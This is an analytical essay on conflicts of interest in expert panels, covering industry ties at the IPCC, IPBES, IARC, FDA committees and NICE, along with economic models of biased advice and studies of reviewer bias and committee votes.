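In September 2026 the Guardian and other news organisations published an investigation of the IPCC report's authors. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* reports that the investigation found 20 cases that raised strong concerns about conflicts of interest, 11 of them involving authors linked to Saudi Arabia. The 20 cases also included ties to environmental campaigning and sustainable finance. A second Aramco employee is one of 14 lead authors of the chapter on energy systems. The IPCC lists this author under Imperial College London, where they hold an honorary post. In *Lobby-Skandal beim Weltklimarat?*, published by a German partner in the investigation, Haas and Denker counted 29 of 223 authors with contacts in the oil and gas industry.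 These numbers can't show whether the ties have affected the text.

The IPCC (2026) announced in March that its conflict committee had reviewed the working groups' annual reports and identified no conflict of interest. The panel told the journalists that a professional affiliation does not by itself create a conflict, and that the working group's vice-chairs had resolved every potential conflict without referring anyone to the committee. One of the seven vice-chairs is a senior adviser to the Saudi energy ministry and has represented the kingdom in UN climate negotiations while holding the post.

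The IPCC argues that no single author or company determines its conclusions, because large, varied teams write its reports and outside experts and governments then review them over several rounds. This reasonably explains how balance can limit one person's influence. But the IPCC keeps the declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Readers can't use them to weigh an author's contribution, and co-authors have no right under the rules to see them. The IPCC therefore lets interested parties take part without the open disclosure that Anderson, Barrow and Conrad proposed as the safeguard.

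### Agrochemical employees in the pollinator assessment

The biodiversity panel IPBES, which plays a similar role for nature, had the same dispute over its first major assessment, on pollinators. In 2014 it emerged that the authors included employees of Bayer and Syngenta, which both sold neonicotinoids, insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees. IPBES's *Pollination assessment experts* lists the Bayer scientist, Christian Maus, as a lead author nominated by CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association. The Syngenta scientist was also a lead author, on the chapter that covered pesticides. Lead authors draft the text, so both scientists had a role in writing the assessment.

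Critics considered the appointments a conflict of interest that put the whole panel's credibility at risk, but other scientists disagreed. Larigauderie, the head of the IPBES secretariat, answered the critics in *Pollinator assessment* (Nature, 2015). In the same month, the member governments adopted the panel's first conflict-of-interest policy. Like the climate panel's policy, it requires officials to judge each person's interests individually and does not bar company employees as a class.

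The finished assessment, which governments approved in 2016, did not clearly favour the manufacturers. It cited evidence that neonicotinoids harm wild pollinators at levels found in real fields, but described the evidence on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting. The European Food Safety Authority, which keeps company employees off its expert panels, concluded in 2018 that most uses of three neonicotinoids posed a risk to both wild bees and honeybees. The authority had two more years of research to draw on and a narrower question to answer, so the difference may have nothing to do with who wrote the reports.

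## The case for taking their evidence but not their vote

The European Food Safety Authority keeps company employees off its expert panels, but those panels rely heavily on studies that manufacturers supply. This is an example of the middle position, in which interested parties may supply evidence and argue about it but not judge it.

The main argument for accepting interested parties' evidence but denying them a vote is that other people can check and correct evidence in a way they cannot with a vote. If a company's study leaves out animals that died early, or compares a new drug with too weak a dose of an old one, a competent critic has a chance of finding the fault and correcting for it. A company scientist who argues that a tumour in rats means nothing for humans has to give reasons, which the panel can test against the data, whereas a panel member can vote on the question without giving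 any.

Courts divide the work similarly. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit hands over documents, calls experts and questions the other side's witnesses, but does not sit on the jury. The opponent's lawyers also check the manufacturer's evidence for mistakes. People who drink contaminated water or take a new drug seldom have anyone doing that for them before a scientific panel, so the panel has to find someone to do it.

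### IARC's members, specialists and observers

IARC created the role of "invited specialist" for experts with conflicts of interest, who join the discussion but take no part in the judgement. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004), written by IARC staff, explained that companies were sponsoring many studies of suspected carcinogens, so some of the people who knew a substance best had taken money from interested parties. The role was meant to resolve the resulting tension between having the best-qualified experts and having evaluations whose impartiality was above question.

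IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rule book for its cancer reviews, defines what each participant may do at a meeting.

| Participant | Draft text | Join the discussion | Decide the classification | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | Only on exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Health agency representative | No | When the chair allows | No | No |
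| Observer | No | When the chair allows | No | No |
| IARC staff | On request | Yes | Only to explain the rules | No |

The exposure section describes how much of a substance is produced, what it is used for and who comes into contact with it. These facts do not settle whether the substance causes cancer, so an invited specialist can draft this section with relatively little risk.

Observers have far less freedom. Under IARC's current guidelines, they may not sit with the experts, even at lunch, or send them papers. A chair may let observers speak, usually after the experts have discussed the data, but they must stay silent once the group starts to evaluate.

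Before inviting anyone to a meeting, IARC has them fill in WHO's declaration form, which covers jobs, consulting, research funding and public statements on the subject. Staff then decide whether any interest should limit the person's role. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report anything missing. Participants update their forms on arrival. Members must also avoid paid work related to the substance until the full report appears. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) gives expert witness work as an example of what this rule forbids.

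The restriction depends on a person's interests, not their employer. When IARC (2018) recruited the group that revised the *Preamble*, it assessed conflicts "irrespective of the sector" in which people worked. A university professor with a manufacturer's grant may therefore be limited to the role of invited specialist.

Somebody still has to decide how large an interest must be to count. IARC's sister programme on cancer prevention held a meeting on lung cancer screening in April 2026, and IARC's *List of Participants* shows how staff decided. They did not publish minor interests, such as shares worth no more than $1,000 in total. One expert who had sat on an advisory board for the drug company AstraZeneca, for a project that had ended two years earlier, served as a full member. Another, whose unit received funding from several companies, including makers of diagnostic tests, served as an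 invited specialist.

Some meetings have no invited specialists. In June 2026 IARC reviewed three phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics. IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) for that meeting has 23 members, four observers and no invited specialists. One observer worked for a manufacturer and represented two trade associations, and another worked for an ExxonMobil research company. The third was a consultant with research funding from ExxonMobil and the American Chemistry Council, and the fourth advised a lobbying firm on one of the phthalates. All four could listen, but unlike invited specialists, they had no right to join the discussion.

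The *Preamble* calls for balance among observers, but that list was not balanced. Cogliano and colleagues had already noted in 2004 that some sectors could afford to send observers more easily than others. The imbalance would matter more if observers had a vote.

IARC also restricts which company evidence its experts may read. For the cancer findings, they generally use only published studies. Makers of pesticides and medicines can submit unpublished studies through a regulator, but only if they make them public in enough detail for outsiders to judge their quality and check for selective reporting. The rule keeps the evidence open to everyone, but it also excludes studies that companies will not release, which became a central complaint about IARC's verdict on the weedkiller glyphosate.

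### The industry representative at the FDA

The FDA consults advisory committees on some new drugs and devices, then makes the decision itself. At a meeting on a drug, according to BioPharma Dive, the company usually presents its data first, FDA reviewers then present their own review of the results, and the committee asks questions and votes. Many committees also include an industry representative, who joins the discussion but does not vote on the product.

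This representative is separate from the company whose drug is under review. In 2019, the FDA invited industry groups to help choose representatives for 17 drug committees (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Seeks Industry Representatives for Advisory Committee Roles*). Under the regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, the representative speaks for the whole industry, not for any one firm or product. Representatives may vote only on procedural matters, such as minutes and meeting dates, and must not engage in "unseemly advocacy". If a matter affects their own employer, they must tell the committee but may stay and discuss the subject in general terms.

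The role contributes little new evidence, because the drug's maker presents the trials. A representative can still explain, for example, whether a manufacturing change the committee wants is practical. Committees generally have to discuss trade secrets without the representative, who may see them only after appointment as a special government employee.

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would limit company employees' service as official committee members wherever the law allowed. Employees could still attend meetings and present their views, serve as representatives where a statute required one, and, in rare cases, serve when nobody outside the regulated companies had the necessary expertise.

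The change was smaller than it sounded. According to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, a 1997 law already required most of the industry members, and they could not vote. BioCentury's *Advisory panels need to be reformed — but not by barring industry voices* (2025) predicted that the effect would be more symbolic than practical and warned that the change could further damage public trust.

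The FDA has since written the policy into its plans for individual committees. Notices from 2026 exclude company employees unless a committee is expected to handle matters for which a statute requires an industry representative. Even then, the representative can no longer count on attending, because according to the FDA, the commissioner or a deputy decides case by case whether to invite them to a meeting. In September, the FDA (2026) announced a national recruitment drive for voting experts and consumer representatives, but did not mention industry representatives.

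Removing the industry representative does not remove industry's ties to the committee. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) reports on a review, led by Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California, of nearly 240 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At almost 40 per cent of them, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At one in ten drug reviews, the group received money from that drug's maker. The review did not establish that these ties changed any votes. But many of the ties were undisclosed, whereas everyone in the room knows whom an industry representative speaks for.

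### Drug appraisal in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the health service in England should pay for new medicines. It judges a drug's value for money as well as its dangers, but its procedure separates supplying evidence, criticising it and making the decision more fully than IARC's or the FDA's does.

NICE first consults the company, doctors and patient groups on the scope, which sets the patients, rival treatments and outcomes it will consider. The company then submits its trials and a working economic model, usually a spreadsheet that predicts the drug's costs and benefits over patients' lives. Its medical director has to confirm in writing that the company has disclosed all the relevant trial data it holds worldwide.

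A public research funder pays an outside assessment group, usually a university team, to spend about two months examining the submission. The group sends the company questions, corrects errors in the model and reruns it with other assumptions. Suppose a cancer drug costs £40,000 more per patient than the existing treatment. The company assumes that the benefit lasts for life and predicts two extra years of good health per patient, at £20,000 for each extra year. If the trial followed patients for only two years, the group may think it more realistic that the benefit fades. If patients gain only one extra year of good health, the cost per year doubles to £40,000, which could turn approval into refusal.

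The company can point out factual errors in the group's report before a separate committee meets. During the public part of the meeting, company staff answer questions and correct mistakes, then leave before the committee decides. If the committee proposes to reject the drug or restrict its use, NICE publishes a draft for comment and the committee meets again. The company and other participants can then appeal.

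NICE's committees include people from the drug and device industries, who must declare their interests and withdraw from topics in which they have a direct financial stake. NICE therefore denies a vote to the party whose product is under review, but not to everyone else in the industry. Many advocates of exclusion would find that too lenient.

### What the supplier leaves out

Advocates of exclusion object that whoever supplies the evidence also chooses what the panel sees. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials, all of the same size, of a drug that does nothing. By chance, some will look good and others bad. If the company submits only the best three, their combined result will typically be about 1.8 standard errors above zero, close to the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. A critic could examine those three trials closely and find no fault, because the error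 comes from leaving out the other seven.

Something similar happened with reboxetine, an antidepressant made by Pfizer. When Germany's drug assessment institute asked for all the trials, the company at first withheld many of them. In 2009 the institute announced that it could not confirm any benefit without them, and Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data. Trials covering about three-quarters of the patients had never been published, and the full set showed that the drug was no better than a placebo. The institute got the data because it knew the trials existed and counted their absence against the drug. Economists who study disclosure by interested parties have worked out when such pressure should succeed.

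Pesticide regulators have had the same trouble. In 2023 the Stockholm researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén identified 35 studies that companies had submitted to the US EPA on pesticides' effects on the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of these studies to EU authorities.

The EU now tries to prevent such omissions by registering studies before anyone knows their results. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority when they plan a study to support an application for a product it will assess, such as a pesticide or food additive. They must give the study's title, scope, laboratory and dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify the authority of these studies, so officials can compare the two lists.

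If the company later leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, the authority treats the application as invalid. The company can add the study and reapply, but the authority then waits six months before it starts checking the new application, a delay that can be expensive for a company with a product waiting to go on sale. The same delay applies if the company relies on a study it should have notified but did not.

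The authority publishes the studies early in its assessment, except for details it accepts as confidential, and asks whether anyone has other relevant data. An independent toxicologist can therefore examine a company's study while the panel is still working.

The rule does not cover studies that companies commissioned before March 2021, which still make up much of the evidence on older products. It covers only studies meant to support an application, so a company might first run a small exploratory study for its own information and drop the product if the result looked bad. The rule also does not help when nobody has studied a danger. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can order a study to verify the evidence and pay for it with public money.

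The middle position therefore first requires a duty on interested parties to submit all their evidence, which works only if the panel can find out what evidence they have. Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar difficulty when they depend on the developer for access.

### Whether an outsider can correct a draft

Full disclosure can also overwhelm a panel. A company may hand over thousands of pages that took its staff years to produce, and committee members with other jobs will not have time to reanalyse them. The panel needs staff or contractors with the time and skill to do this, who do not depend on the company for work. NICE pays for an outside group, while the FDA uses its own reviewers, who can rerun a company's analyses on data from individual patients. IARC relies mainly on its panel members to review one another's work.

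Advocates of participation have a different objection, which is that a scientist who speaks for ten minutes and then leaves cannot correct a draft that others write over several days.

This is a fair criticism of IARC. It does not release its working papers because, it says, they could mislead readers about the group's eventual consensus. The American Chemistry Council complains that IARC generally accepts only studies that have passed independent peer review but does not submit its own reviews to it. IARC's advisory group replied that several members check each draft before the subgroup and then the full group review it, a process it considered more rigorous than peer review at a typical journal.

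IARC also takes precautions against members who favour their own research. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, explain that someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary. Such checks should catch many errors, but they are less likely to catch one that comes from something only the manufacturer knows, such as a change in the product halfway through a long study. IARC could presumably invite written factual corrections to its descriptions of studies, and publish them with its answers, without revealing the proposed classification.

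The objection is weaker against NICE, where the company can comment on the scope before drafting begins, and later on the assessment group's report and the committee's draft. Written comments may well be better than a seat on the committee for correcting technical mistakes, because the company has weeks to prepare them and the committee can check them. They are worse for conveying tacit knowledge, which invited specialists could supply at IARC if it used them more often.

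A right of reply is of little use to a company that cannot inspect the analysis behind the criticism. In an appraisal of drugs for Alzheimer's disease, NICE relied on an economic model prepared by its assessment group, and gave the manufacturer Eisai a version that Eisai could read but not run. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release the working version, so that Eisai could test how different assumptions changed the results.

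Such rights delay the decision with each round of comments. They also give an advantage to large companies, which can fill every round with expert argument while a patient group struggles to answer one. NICE reduces the imbalance by giving patient and professional groups the right to comment and appeal too. It also limits appeals to claims that it acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion on the evidence. A panel that upholds an appeal can send the case back to the committee but cannot approve the drug itself.

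## What a panel loses when it removes an informed but biased member

A panel that removes a biased member also loses what that member knew, so its answer may become less accurate. Whether it does depends on how biased the member was, how useful their knowledge was and how much influence they had.

### The error with and without an insider

In a hypothetical example, a panel wants to estimate the highest safe daily dose of a chemical, in milligrams. Its estimate is right on average but has a variance of 4, so it typically misses the true dose by about 2 milligrams. A scientist who works for the manufacturer knows the chemical better, and their estimate has a variance of only 1. But it is too high on average by a fixed amount, b, the bias left after the panel has made any correction it can.

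The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses, counts both scatter and bias. It is 4 for the panel and 1 + b² for the insider. Suppose the panel gives the insider's estimate a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. If the random errors in the two estimates are independent, the combined error is

w²(B + b²) + (1 − w)²A

where A is the panel's variance of 4 and B is the insider's variance of 1.

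If b is 2, the insider's error is 5, which is worse than the panel's. A simple average of the two estimates has an error of 2.25, because averaging halves the bias and cancels much of the scatter. If b is 4, the average has an error of 5.25, and the panel would do better alone. The average is better than the panel's own estimate only when the bias is below about 3.3 milligrams.

A panel that suspects a large bias can give the insider less weight. The best weight is A/(A + B + b²), which is 4/21, or about 19 per cent, for a bias of 4. The error is then about 3.24, compared with 4 for the panel alone.

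| Bias left after correction | Error with equal weights | Best weight for the insider | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 44% | 2.22 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 19% | 3.24 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 10% | 3.61 |

The best weight for the insider's estimate is always above zero, however large the bias. The panel doesn't have to find this weight exactly, since including the insider improves the panel's estimate at any positive weight below twice the best one. For a bias of 4, any positive weight under 38 per cent helps. But the possible gain shrinks as the bias grows, and with a bias of 6 even the best weight removes less than a tenth of the error.

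Rough knowledge of a member's bias helps a great deal. A panel may know the bias's direction and likely range even if, as advocates of exclusion object, nobody knows how large it is. If the insider overstates the safe dose by between 2 and 6 milligrams, with every value equally likely, the panel can subtract 4 milligrams from the insider's estimate. If the panel then gives the corrected estimate the best weight, the combined error falls to about 1.47.

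This calculation makes two assumptions that favour keeping the insider. The first is that the panel's random errors are independent of the insider's. If both rely on the same company studies, they will share some mistakes. With a correlation of one half between their random errors, the lowest possible error for a bias of 4 rises from 3.24 to 3.53. The second assumption, built into squared error, is that a limit that is too high is no worse than one that is too low. People who consume the chemical would presumably consider a limit that is too high worse, and a manufacturer's bias pushes the limit in that direction.

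### When the panel cannot choose the weight

On this arithmetic, bias alone does not justify exclusion. Advocates of exclusion need a further reason, and the most obvious is that panels seldom weight their members' judgments. They give each member one vote or look for a text that everyone will sign.

Suppose a panel of twelve averages its members' estimates, the insiders all know the same things and share a bias of 4, and the other members together are as accurate as before. With one insider, whose estimate has a weight of 8 per cent, the panel's error is 3.48, compared with 4 without insiders. The error is 3.67 with four insiders and 4.31 with five, at which point the panel would do better without them. WHO's aim of a majority of experts without declared interests would allow five insiders out of twelve. Equal voting therefore supports a limit on the number of insiders more clearly than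 a complete ban.

Consensus rules are more dangerous because one member can block publication. If the panel's best estimate is 9 milligrams and one member refuses to sign anything below 12, the panel must publish 12 or nothing. A manufacturer may be content with no estimate, because its product stays on sale in the meantime.

A member also gains weight by persuading colleagues. If one member of a panel of twelve is an insider and each of the other eleven moves a third of the way towards the insider's estimate, the insider's effective weight rises from 8 to 39 per cent. For a bias of 4, that is just enough to make the panel less accurate than it would be without the insider.

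*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 proposed research projects and could change their scores after seeing those of others. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical scores than to raise one after seeing better scores. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field made no measurable difference. If toxicologists behave the same way, a panel member who attacks a study that found harm will sway colleagues more easily than one who praises a reassuring study.

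The remaining reason to exclude the insider is that a person with money at stake can choose what to report, and may change the report once the panel starts correcting for bias. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes the insider's estimates are always too high by the same few milligrams.

### Facts that a panel can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most economic theories of communication assume either that people can withhold information but not lie about it ("verifiable disclosure"), or that they can say whatever they like without penalty ("cheap talk"). A company's test results mostly fit the first assumption, at least if inspectors can examine the raw data.

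A sceptical panel can work out facts that an interested party would like to hide. Suppose the panel knows that a company has tested a chemical and scored its damage from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), with each score equally likely. If the company says nothing, the panel might assume the average score of 3. A company with a 1 or a 2 would then do better to publish. The panel should therefore take silence to mean a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a company with a 3 should publish too. The remaining scores, 4 and 5, average 4.5, so a company with a 4 should also publish. Only a company with a 5 has no reason to publish, so the panel can treat silence as a 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

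*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that information from a single interested party may be enough for a decision-maker who understands the party's strategy, knows what it wants and is well informed about the relevant variables. Germany's drug assessment institute was close to this position when it assessed reboxetine, because it knew that trials were missing. A committee that takes a company's file at face value has no such protection against being misled.

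The process also fails if the panel does not know what the company could have shown. Suppose only half of all companies have run the test, and the others cannot prove that they haven't. Some silent companies then have nothing to hide, so a company with a 4 or a 5 can stay silent among them. The panel can do no better than treat every silent company as about a 3.4. This benefits the company with a 5 and makes an honest company that never ran the test look worse than average.

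*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a more general version of this problem, in which the judge is unsure of the facts and also of how much the witness knows. Unravelling fails because of that second uncertainty. Outsiders who ask about an AI company's private tests often face the same difficulty. The EU's rule on notifying studies in advance is a direct remedy. It would work just as well for a company with no seat on the panel, so the middle position appears to lose little for checkable facts.

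### Opinions that a panel cannot check

Panels also need opinions. A company toxicologist may say that a tumour in mice has no relevance for people, and that judgement may rest partly on experience that no document can confirm.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of advice that the recipient cannot check. In a simple version, a chemical's safety is a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (harmless), with every value equally likely. Only the insider knows the number. The panel wants to publish the true figure, but the insider wants it to publish a figure 0.05 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the published figure and the one it wants, and both sides know about the bias.

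The panel cannot correct for the insider's bias just by subtracting 0.05 from whatever the insider says. An insider who expects this will add 0.10 instead of 0.05, and a panel that expects that will subtract 0.10. Each larger correction gives the insider a reason to exaggerate more, so the panel cannot believe an exact figure. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the panel could remove any bias it knew about.

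Vaguer statements can still be credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the insider in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. With a bias of 0.05, there are at most three ranges:

- from 0 to 0.133, for which the panel publishes the midpoint, 0.067;
- from 0.133 to 0.467, for which it publishes 0.3;
- from 0.467 to 1, for which it publishes 0.733.

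Suppose an insider knows that the true figure is 0.133 and wants the panel to publish 0.183. That is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so the insider gains nothing by claiming the higher range. An insider who knows that the true figure is slightly lower would lose by claiming the higher range, because the panel would publish a figure too far above the one that insider wants.

Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. Four ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges do not fit, and the panel can learn nothing from the insider. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected some statements in the original proof without changing the theorem.

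The ranges are narrowest at the dangerous end of the scale, so an insider who admits that a chemical is very dangerous gives the panel fairly precise information. If the insider calls it safe, its actual safety could fall almost anywhere in the upper half of the scale. Panels already seem to reason this way when they take more notice of a company scientist who reports harm.

A small bias leaves most of the information intact. With no advice, the panel's best guess is 0.5 and its mean squared error is about 0.083. The three-range report reduces the error to 0.016, a fall of 81 per cent. With a bias of 0.1, the best possible report removes 63 per cent of the error, and with a bias of 0.2 only 27 per cent. These figures assume that the panel and the insider settle on the most informative arrangement. It is always possible instead that the panel ignores the insider and the insider has no reason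 to be informative.

The same model also supports giving insiders a vote. If the panel let the insider choose the figure, the result would always be 0.05 too high, with a squared error of 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error that remains when the insider only advises. The error is smaller because an insider who makes the decision has no need to distort the information. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that handing over a decision can be better than asking for advice when the bias is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

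This is a difficulty for the middle position, but the example exaggerates it. In the model, the panel has no information of its own and knows that the bias is small. A bias of 0.3 would give an error of 0.09, which is larger than the error from the panel's uninformed guess. An actual panel can also ask for the reasons behind an opinion and test some of them against data.

### Opposed advocates

Another way to deal with a biased expert is to hear one with the opposite bias. If a rival or a campaign group can find and publish a bad test result, the company gains less by withholding it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the panel's need for its own knowledge and scepticism. Two manufacturers of the same chemical don't meet this condition, because both would want to hide the same result. In many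 other cases, the panel needs both competing parties and its own scepticism.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a different reason for using opposed parties, based on the incentive to look for evidence. Suppose a panel hires one investigator to look for evidence of both harm and safety, but can base the investigator's reward only on the decision it reaches. Strong evidence on one side changes the decision and earns a reward, but strong evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the decision the same as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence of harm therefore has little reason to keep looking for evidence of safety. Two advocates who each gain only if their own side prevails both have a reason to keep looking.

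Neither advocate will volunteer evidence that helps the other side, so the panel has to rely on the opponent to find it. That takes money and access to data, which patient groups and exposed communities often lack. NICE's outside assessment group partly fills this gap, although its job is to test the company's case rather than defeat it.

### Selective sharing without false results

*Strategic Argumentation* models an adviser who may be honest or may have an agenda. The adviser can leave out evidence, as a company does when it submits only its best trials, but cannot invent it. An adviser with an agenda has a reason to include a few unfavourable facts, because a completely one-sided account would reveal the agenda. A submission that looks balanced is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it appears.

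The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner applied the idea to industry campaigns in a 2020 paper on propaganda and policymakers. They simulated scientists who experimented to find out which of two actions worked better and shared their results. The simulated policymakers ran no experiments but read results from some scientists and from a propagandist, who passed on only those genuine results that favored the worse action. In many runs, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became confident that the worse action was better.

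Small studies make it easier for a company to find results that appear to clear its product. Suppose a chemical is harmful, and in a comparison of one exposed animal with one unexposed animal, the exposed one does worse 60 per cent of the time. In a study of ten such pairs, there is about a 17 per cent chance that the exposed animal does worse in fewer than half, which would make the chemical look harmless. In a study of 100 pairs, the chance is under 2 per cent. If scientists divide 1,000 pairs into 100 small studies, the company can expect about 17 of them to favour its product. If they divide the same pairs into ten large studies, it will probably find none.

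Companies can bias a field without selecting results, by choosing which scientists to fund. Bruner and Bennett Holman showed this in another simulation, published in 2017. Their scientists pick research methods in good faith, and some methods happen to favour a company's product. The company funds scientists who already use those methods, and these scientists then publish more and attract more followers. The whole field drifts towards the company's view, though nobody has changed their mind for money. Holman and Bruner compared this with the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Companies supported researchers who measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, but a large US trial, reported in 1989, showed that two of the drugs increased deaths.

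Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. If these mechanisms do operate, even independent panel members would read a literature that the company had helped to shape, and they might trust it more because the people who wrote it were sincere. The better protection is probably to fund large public studies and make sure the panel reads all the results.

### Grant reviewers who were better informed and more biased

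Theory can't show how real experts' knowledge compares with their bias. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured both among scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the agency's main research grant. Committee members score each application anonymously, and the NIH funds those with the best average scores until the money runs out.

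Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer probably understands the research better than other panel members do, but may also want that kind of research to get more money. NIH rules already barred applicants' coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so the remaining bias was mainly intellectual rather than personal or financial.

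Good scientists get more citations and also write better applications, so a simple comparison would not have worked. Li instead used the committees' mix of permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. Both groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. They typically write the first assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting, compared with one or two for a temporary member. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones.

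Li also needed to measure the quality of applications that the NIH had rejected. Applicants for this grant usually have much of the research under way, so they often publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li matched each application's title to papers that the same scientists published within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have funded them, and counted the papers' citations.

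Each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21 per cent, because of bias rather than the quality of the work. But close reviewers were also better at recognising good work. An improvement in quality of one standard deviation, equal to 51 more citations, raised an applicant's chance of funding by 1.6 points if the one close reviewer was a permanent member, but by only 0.7 points if that reviewer was a temporary member.

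Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, which would have removed both the bias and the additional knowledge. About 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded research would have received about 3 per cent fewer citations. On balance, the reviewers close to applicants therefore did slightly more good than harm, though Li described the advantage as weak.

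*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of the study, adapts Sobel and Crawford's model to explain why a committee would listen to such reviewers despite their bias. In the adapted model, a reviewer benefits personally when related work wins funding. If the benefit is small, the committee accepts a few undeserving applications in return for better information about the rest. If the benefit is above a certain level, the committee does best to ignore the reviewer's advice on related work, so it also loses the useful information in that advice.

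Li estimated the 3 per cent figure with a statistical model and did not observe committees that had replaced their closest experts. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for unusual work that few people follow up at first. The average also does not show whom bias harms. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like a club may discourage newcomers. Li also said that asking experts for all their information without their conflicts of interest is "a much harder problem".

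Evidence from China points the other way. Huang and coauthors (2022) studied grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one of the world's largest research funders. Researchers connected to a review panel member were more likely to win, and closer connections were associated with a larger advantage. Yet the connected researchers had lower publication quality and fewer first-author papers than the unconnected ones. If connections had mainly helped panels recognise good work, one would expect the connected researchers to have had the stronger records. The kind of connection may explain why the findings differ, since a panel member can know an applicant without being an expert in the applicant's subject.

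Neither study shows how a manufacturer's money affects a judgement of danger. A reviewer who favours a neighbouring field still wants good science from it, whereas a company can profit from a mistaken finding of safety. Financial ties could therefore produce a larger bias than Li found, with no more knowledge to offset it. The FDA's drug committees offer a more direct test.

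## Drug advisory committees: whether financial ties change votes, and what exclusion did to expertise

Members of the FDA's drug committees vote in public and declare their financial ties, so researchers can check whether ties and votes are related. A typical question is whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. All members at a meeting have seen the same data, so comparing those with and without ties holds the drug constant. In 2007 Congress restricted the waivers that let members with ties take part, so researchers can also compare committees before and after the change. The votes are only advice, but the FDA follows its committees' recommendations in full 84 per cent of the time, according to government figures cited in *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

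### The 2005 vote on three painkillers

In February 2005 a 32-member FDA panel considered three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that trials had linked to heart attacks and strokes. Merck had withdrawn one of them, Vioxx, five months earlier. The panel voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on sale, 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The New York Times then reported that ten panellists had ties to the drugs' makers.

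In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) reported that members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the ten members who had ties, the panel would have opposed Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8, reversing two of the three outcomes.

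This doesn't prove that money changed the ten members' minds. Arthritis specialists, who prescribe these drugs, may have been both more likely to consult for the makers and more impressed by the benefits. The case is also a poor guide to how often ties matter, because it is famous for having such a large split. The FDA did not follow the majority on Bextra, and in April it asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, partly because of rare but severe skin reactions.

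### Ties to the sponsor and ties to its competitors

Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, and colleagues read the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 to look for a general pattern. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but the FDA recused committee members only about 1 per cent of the time. Only 76 meetings had an analysable yes-or-no vote on a particular product, and the researchers chose one question from each.

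At meetings where the vote was split, members with any conflict of interest were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as members without one. If 60 of every 100 members without a conflict voted yes, about 66 of every 100 with a conflict would. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.17, so the link was weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

Separating this result by type of tie makes it harder to interpret. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, even though approval usually reduces a competitor's sales. Members with ties to the maker itself, known as the sponsor, seemed less likely to support it, with a ratio of 0.74. But that comparison used only 11 meetings, and its confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

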